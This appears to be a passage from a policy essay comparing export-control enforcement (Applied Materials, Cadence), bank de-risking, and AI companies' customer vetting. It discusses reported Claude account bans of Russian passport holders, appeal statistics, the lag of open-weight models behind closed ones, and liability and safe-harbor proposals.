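Applied may not have weighed a fine against its sales. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) treats the case as active evasion. The order is milder and accepts that Applied's compliance staff believed enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the machines into foreign goods. That test comes from customs law and doesn't appear in the export rules.

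The mistake suited Applied, which had begun planning the Korean route in spring 2020 because it expected restrictions on SMIC. The day after BIS's letter, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. But Applied also requested more than 100 licences for shipments to SMIC between 2020 and 2022, which a company trying to avoid notice would be unlikely to do. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

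Applied's software correctly blocked shipments to SMIC, but its compliance staff overrode the block by hand whenever a shipment passed their "substantial transformation" checklist.

### The people who knew the customer

Cadence Design Systems sells software and hardware for designing chips. Its Chinese subsidiary sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its supercomputers, which BIS linked to nuclear weapons work. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing that day. The subsidiary kept selling to the university under the Central South name until September 2020.

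The customer's listed address didn't exist, but it differed by a few letters from a real one on the university's campus. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, employees in several departments had stronger clues than that:

| Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | The customer's people had university email addresses | Kept selling |
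| Technicians | The equipment was on what one called a "military based campus" | Installed and repaired it |
| A finance executive | Credit checks had found almost nothing about the customer | Suggested relying on its payment history |
| A regional vice president | The customer designed chips for a listed supercomputer programme | Personally approved two sales |

Some of the sales staff helped hide the customer's identity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Employees involved in the sales earned commissions.

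When export questions came up in January 2019, Cadence asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Searching its own email for the university's name would have been a better test.

Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, after a change in the export rules led them to look more closely at customers. They stopped sales to the alias, but Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". A deputy general counsel supplied the draft letters. Cadence cut off Phytium in March 2021, eight days before BIS listed it.

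Insiders undermined the checks in many of the other cases too. Danske's branch staff set up shell companies for customers, a money launderer gave TD employees gift cards, and prosecutors accuse Super Micro's co-founder of helping to divert servers. The compliance department depends for information on the employees who deal with a customer, because they usually know the most about it, but they also usually gain the most from keeping it.

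Employees involved in an illegal sale may also have left before the company is penalized. Cadence's first illegal sale was in 2015, and many of the employees quoted in the order had left by the time the company was penalized in 2025. A company could hold back part of the commission on sensitive accounts for several years. It could also give compliance staff direct access to service reports and expense claims, such as the Cadence salesman's expense report that named the university twice.

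AI companies have this problem mainly with their largest customers. A salesperson who wants a $5 million contract may vouch for a reseller without asking who its users are. Customers who sign up on a website never deal with a salesperson, so nobody on commission can help them pass the check. But they also never get a visit from a technician like the one who noticed the military campus.

### Do penalties change conduct?

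The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that its civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and it credits the administration with "restoring the power of deterrence".

BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in 53 cases in fiscal 2025, but $95 million of that came from a single case, against Cadence. The other 52 penalties averaged about $245,000, which a large exporter would hardly notice. Penalties also measure enforcement rather than compliance, so exporters could be breaking the rules as often as before.

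Large export penalties come too late to judge much about whether they deter violations. Cadence's violations ended in 2021 and Applied's in 2022, before Seagate paid its $300 million, so Seagate's penalty could not have deterred them. Prosecutors date most of the alleged Super Micro scheme to 2024 and 2025, so the penalty apparently didn't deter everyone, but nobody can count the schemes it prevented.

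The best experimental evidence comes from the emails to company formation firms. American firms were less likely to offer to form a company without identification when an email mentioned that the tax authority enforced the disclosure rules. So a plausible threat of enforcement seems to change some behaviour, even without a fine. But most of the firms willing to break the rules were still willing after the reminder.

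An exporter should fear losing the right to trade more than a fine. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, and its settlement includes a suspended three-year ban on exporting. Under the order, BIS can activate the ban if Applied fails to pay or doesn't complete two audits on time, which Applied carries out itself. The order doesn't list a bad audit result as a reason to activate the ban, so the threat is weaker than it looks.

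BIS could also have trouble carrying out such a threat against a company that so many chip factories depend on, so a smaller exporter has more reason to believe the threat.

Penalties can also fall on individuals. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for Applied's shipments no longer work there, which probably deters their successors more than a company penalty equal to three and a half days of revenue.

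### Dropping whole groups of customers

Banks often protect themselves by *de-risking*, which the US Treasury defines as indiscriminately cutting off or restricting broad groups of customers instead of assessing each customer's risk (Davis Polk, *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*). The Treasury considers this inconsistent with the risk-based approach banks are supposed to follow.

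The Treasury's 2023 strategy names three groups that have suffered most: smaller money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondent accounts. None of these earns a bank much. ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023), from an American association of community banks, highlights the Treasury's finding that the cost of compliance is a key factor. If checking a charity properly costs $3,000 a year and its account brings in $1,000, the bank loses money even if it is certain the charity is honest.

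British figures show how many customers banks and other financial firms now drop. The table comes from FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a response by the Financial Conduct Authority to a freedom of information request:

| Year | Customer relationships ended for financial crime reasons |
|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 45,091 |
| 2018/19 | 189,801 |
| 2020/21 | 340,133 |
| 2022/23 | 317,290 |
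| 2023/24 | 408,218 |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 |

The number rose tenfold from 2017 to 2025, but it is hard to believe that the number of financial criminals in Britain did too. Some of these customers were criminals, though the figures don't show how many. Some of the rise may also reflect better detection or changes in which firms report.

APPG on Fair Business Banking (2024), a group of British parliamentarians, reports that when a country such as Somalia, Iran or Russia comes into conflict with the West, banks write to people from that country who live in Britain to say that their accounts will close. The group believes that most of those affected had done nothing wrong. However, it had spoken to many of them, and few people would tell a parliamentary inquiry that their bank was right to close their account.

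Banks drop other banks too. The Bank for International Settlements' *New correspondent banking data* counts, for each pair of countries, how many banks in one receive payment messages from the other. The total fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* puts the decline at about a quarter by 2022, with the decline slowing since. Cross-border payments kept growing over the same period, so more money now passes through fewer banks.

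Mergers and low profits probably explain some of this decline. Still, a small bank in a poor country can lose its dollar account because it sends too few payments to justify the checks. Danske was valuable enough that an American bank kept it as a customer even after dropping its Estonian branch.

### Russian passports and Claude

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was a Russian living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and the company had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans, according to Meduza.

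Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them in late October. Its published rules don't mention nationality. Anthropic lists four reasons why it may ban an account after an identity check: repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating the account from an unsupported location, breaking the terms of service, and being under 18. The user in Georgia published a letter that cited "a large number of signals" of a violation but did not identify the violation.

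Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's rules exclude employees of companies registered in Russia, even if they work abroad. Some of the banned users may have worked for such companies, and others may have connected from Russia in the past. Anthropic may also have asked some people for identification because it already suspected them, and might have banned them whatever passport they held.

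Chinese passport holders had mixed results, which is evidence against a simple ban by nationality, at least for China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second on 12 November. Others kept their access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the Russian bans.

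The most likely explanation is that Anthropic treats a Russian passport as evidence that its holder is in Russia, which is a reasonable first guess. But if 80% of the Russian passport holders it checked were in Russia, banning them all would wrongly exclude the other 20%. Meduza reports that the bans hit people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. Asking passport holders for a visa and a recent utility bill would distinguish many of the people living abroad from those in Russia, although forgers would try to supply both documents.

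Anthropic has published figures on bans in general, but they cover the months before these complaints:

| | July to December 2024 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4% | 11% |

The older figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the newer ones from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The success rate of appeals more than doubled, which could mean that Anthropic now makes more mistakes or has become better at correcting them.

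Anthropic later judged at least 42,000 of its bans to be wrong, or 0.4% of the total. If the 11% success rate for appeals applied to everyone it banned, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is surely too high, because an honest customer is more likely to appeal than a spammer with many accounts. The true number could still be well above 42,000, since some honest people give up and some valid appeals fail.

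A wrongly banned customer can't appeal effectively without knowing which rule they are accused of breaking. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it refused or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It could also tell banned users which rule it believes they broke. Explaining exactly how it detected the violation would help people evade the rules, but saying "we believe you are in Russia" would reveal little about its methods and let an honest customer know what to disprove.

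Britain can review account closures without revealing secrets to the customer. A customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can examine sensitive evidence from the bank and order it to reopen the account, as the FCA has explained. New British rules also require banks to give customers longer notice and an explanation, except in some cases of suspected crime. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that the rules were expected to apply to contracts agreed from 28 April 2026. AI companies could appoint an outside reviewer with similar access to evidence, at least for customers who had paid for months and lost work when their account closed.

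### Where the refused go

A Somali family in London whose money-transfer firm has lost its bank account still needs to support relatives in Mogadishu. They can give cash to an informal broker, who messages a partner in Mogadishu to pay out the same amount, so no bank has a record of the family's payment. The two brokers settle up later, perhaps by shipping goods.

The Treasury accepts that de-risking drives money out of the regulated system. Central Banking's *New data reveals 20% drop in correspondent banking* reports the same fear of "shadow payments" when banks lose their foreign links. If bank monitoring is most useful for the records it gives investigators, it becomes less useful each time an honest family switches to cash, because those records become less complete. Criminals' cash also becomes harder to detect when more honest people use cash.

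A refused importer can look for an exporter in another country. American export law has a test for this, called *foreign availability*. An item meets the test if buyers can get a comparable one from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The government may then lift the control, though it can keep it on national security grounds.

Applied's case shows how hard it is to judge whether a customer could buy elsewhere. Applied believed that foreign rivals could replace most of what it sold, and the Bureau of Industry and Security admits that allies' controls on chip-making equipment still don't match its own. But SMIC's leaders pressed Applied to ship the implanters quickly because a factory's expansion was waiting on them. If rivals' machines had been just as good and available just as quickly, SMIC could have bought those. An exporter has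 an interest in claiming that its customers can buy elsewhere, though it may also believe this.

AI customers who are refused can use a relay service or a stand-in's passport. The Russian in New Zealand might now pay $60 for someone else's identity, although he may have been entitled to use Claude under his own name. Wrongful bans send honest customers to the same people who help dishonest ones, which makes that business more profitable.

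They can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. Such a model easily passes the quantity part of the foreign availability test because anyone can copy it. The remaining question is whether it is as good as the restricted one.

### How much time vetting buys

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in cybersecurity, where vetting matters more.

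Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. If the cybersecurity gap applies to it, an open-weight model with similar abilities should appear between early December 2026 and early January 2027. It could take longer if Mythos 5 was further ahead than the models Epoch AI compared, or if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models. Either way, vetting seems to restrict access to a particular level of hacking ability for months rather than years.

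Six months can be enough to do some good. Let *G* be the gap in months, *D* the time defenders need to find a flaw with the vetted model, and *R* the time users take to install the repair. Vetting has protected them from attackers who are waiting for an open model if:

*D* + *R* < *G*

If defenders find a flaw in one month and a hospital installs the repair three months later, the hospital is safe before the open model arrives in month six, while a hospital that takes eight months is still exposed when it arrives. Vetting therefore helps more if the approved customers include the people who maintain widely used software, and if the hospitals that depend on that software install repairs quickly.

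Once an open-weight model catches up, the same check does much less good. It still inconveniences criminals who can't run a large model themselves, but they may be able to rent one from a less careful company. Honest customers still face just as much paperwork. An AI company should review each restriction when a comparable open model appears, and move its strictest checks to newer abilities. OpenAI already does something like this by generally leaving its newest models out of Daybreak Blue.

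### What the law asks of AI companies

AI companies have fewer legal duties to vet customers than banks or exporters have, and less protection when they try:

| | Bank | Exporter | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to identify customers | Yes | For sensitive sales and listed parties | No general duty in the United States |
| Penalty for serving a bad one | Fines, forfeiture and limits on growth | Fines and loss of export rights | Mainly under sanctions law, export orders or lawsuits |
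| Legal protection | From lawsuits over suspicious activity reports | May normally believe a customer unless there is a red flag | Mostly its own contract terms |
| Refused customer's remedy | In Britain, an ombudsman | A licence application | The company's own appeal process |

Sanctions law applies to AI companies as it does to other American businesses. Export law can also apply, as Anthropic learned in June 2026, and the November rule covers some data centres. But the government never completed its 2024 plan to make cloud providers identify foreign customers.

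The penalty formula for exports would suit AI badly because it isn't based on the harm that one exploit could cause. The maximum penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount of at least $300,000, whichever is higher. Doubling the transaction value gives $7.8 million for a $3.9 million ion implanter, but only $400 for a month of Claude at $200.

Lawmakers could instead make AI companies pay for the damage their customers do. Suppose one in 10,000 penetration testers will use a model to cause $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $5,000 per tester, while a tester who pays $200 a month brings in $2,400 a year. An AI company liable for all the damage would lose money on testers as a group and drop them, as banks drop charities. That could leave everyone worse off, because the repairs each honest tester makes may be worth far more than $5,000, though the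 company would receive none of that benefit.

A *safe harbor* would protect a company from liability if it had vetted its customers properly. If good checks cut the risk to one in 50,000, the expected damage would fall to $1,000 per tester. If the checks cost $300, the company could afford them and keep its honest customers. The disadvantage is that victims would have to recover their losses from the criminal or an insurer.

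A safe harbor could also end up protecting companies for their paperwork. The written policies at Danske's Estonian branch mostly complied with the law, and Applied had a checklist. A regulator should test what a company does in practice. It could send each AI company 40 applicants with false stories and 40 honest ones who look unusual, such as a Russian engineer with a New Zealand visa, and withhold the protection from any company that did badly with either group.
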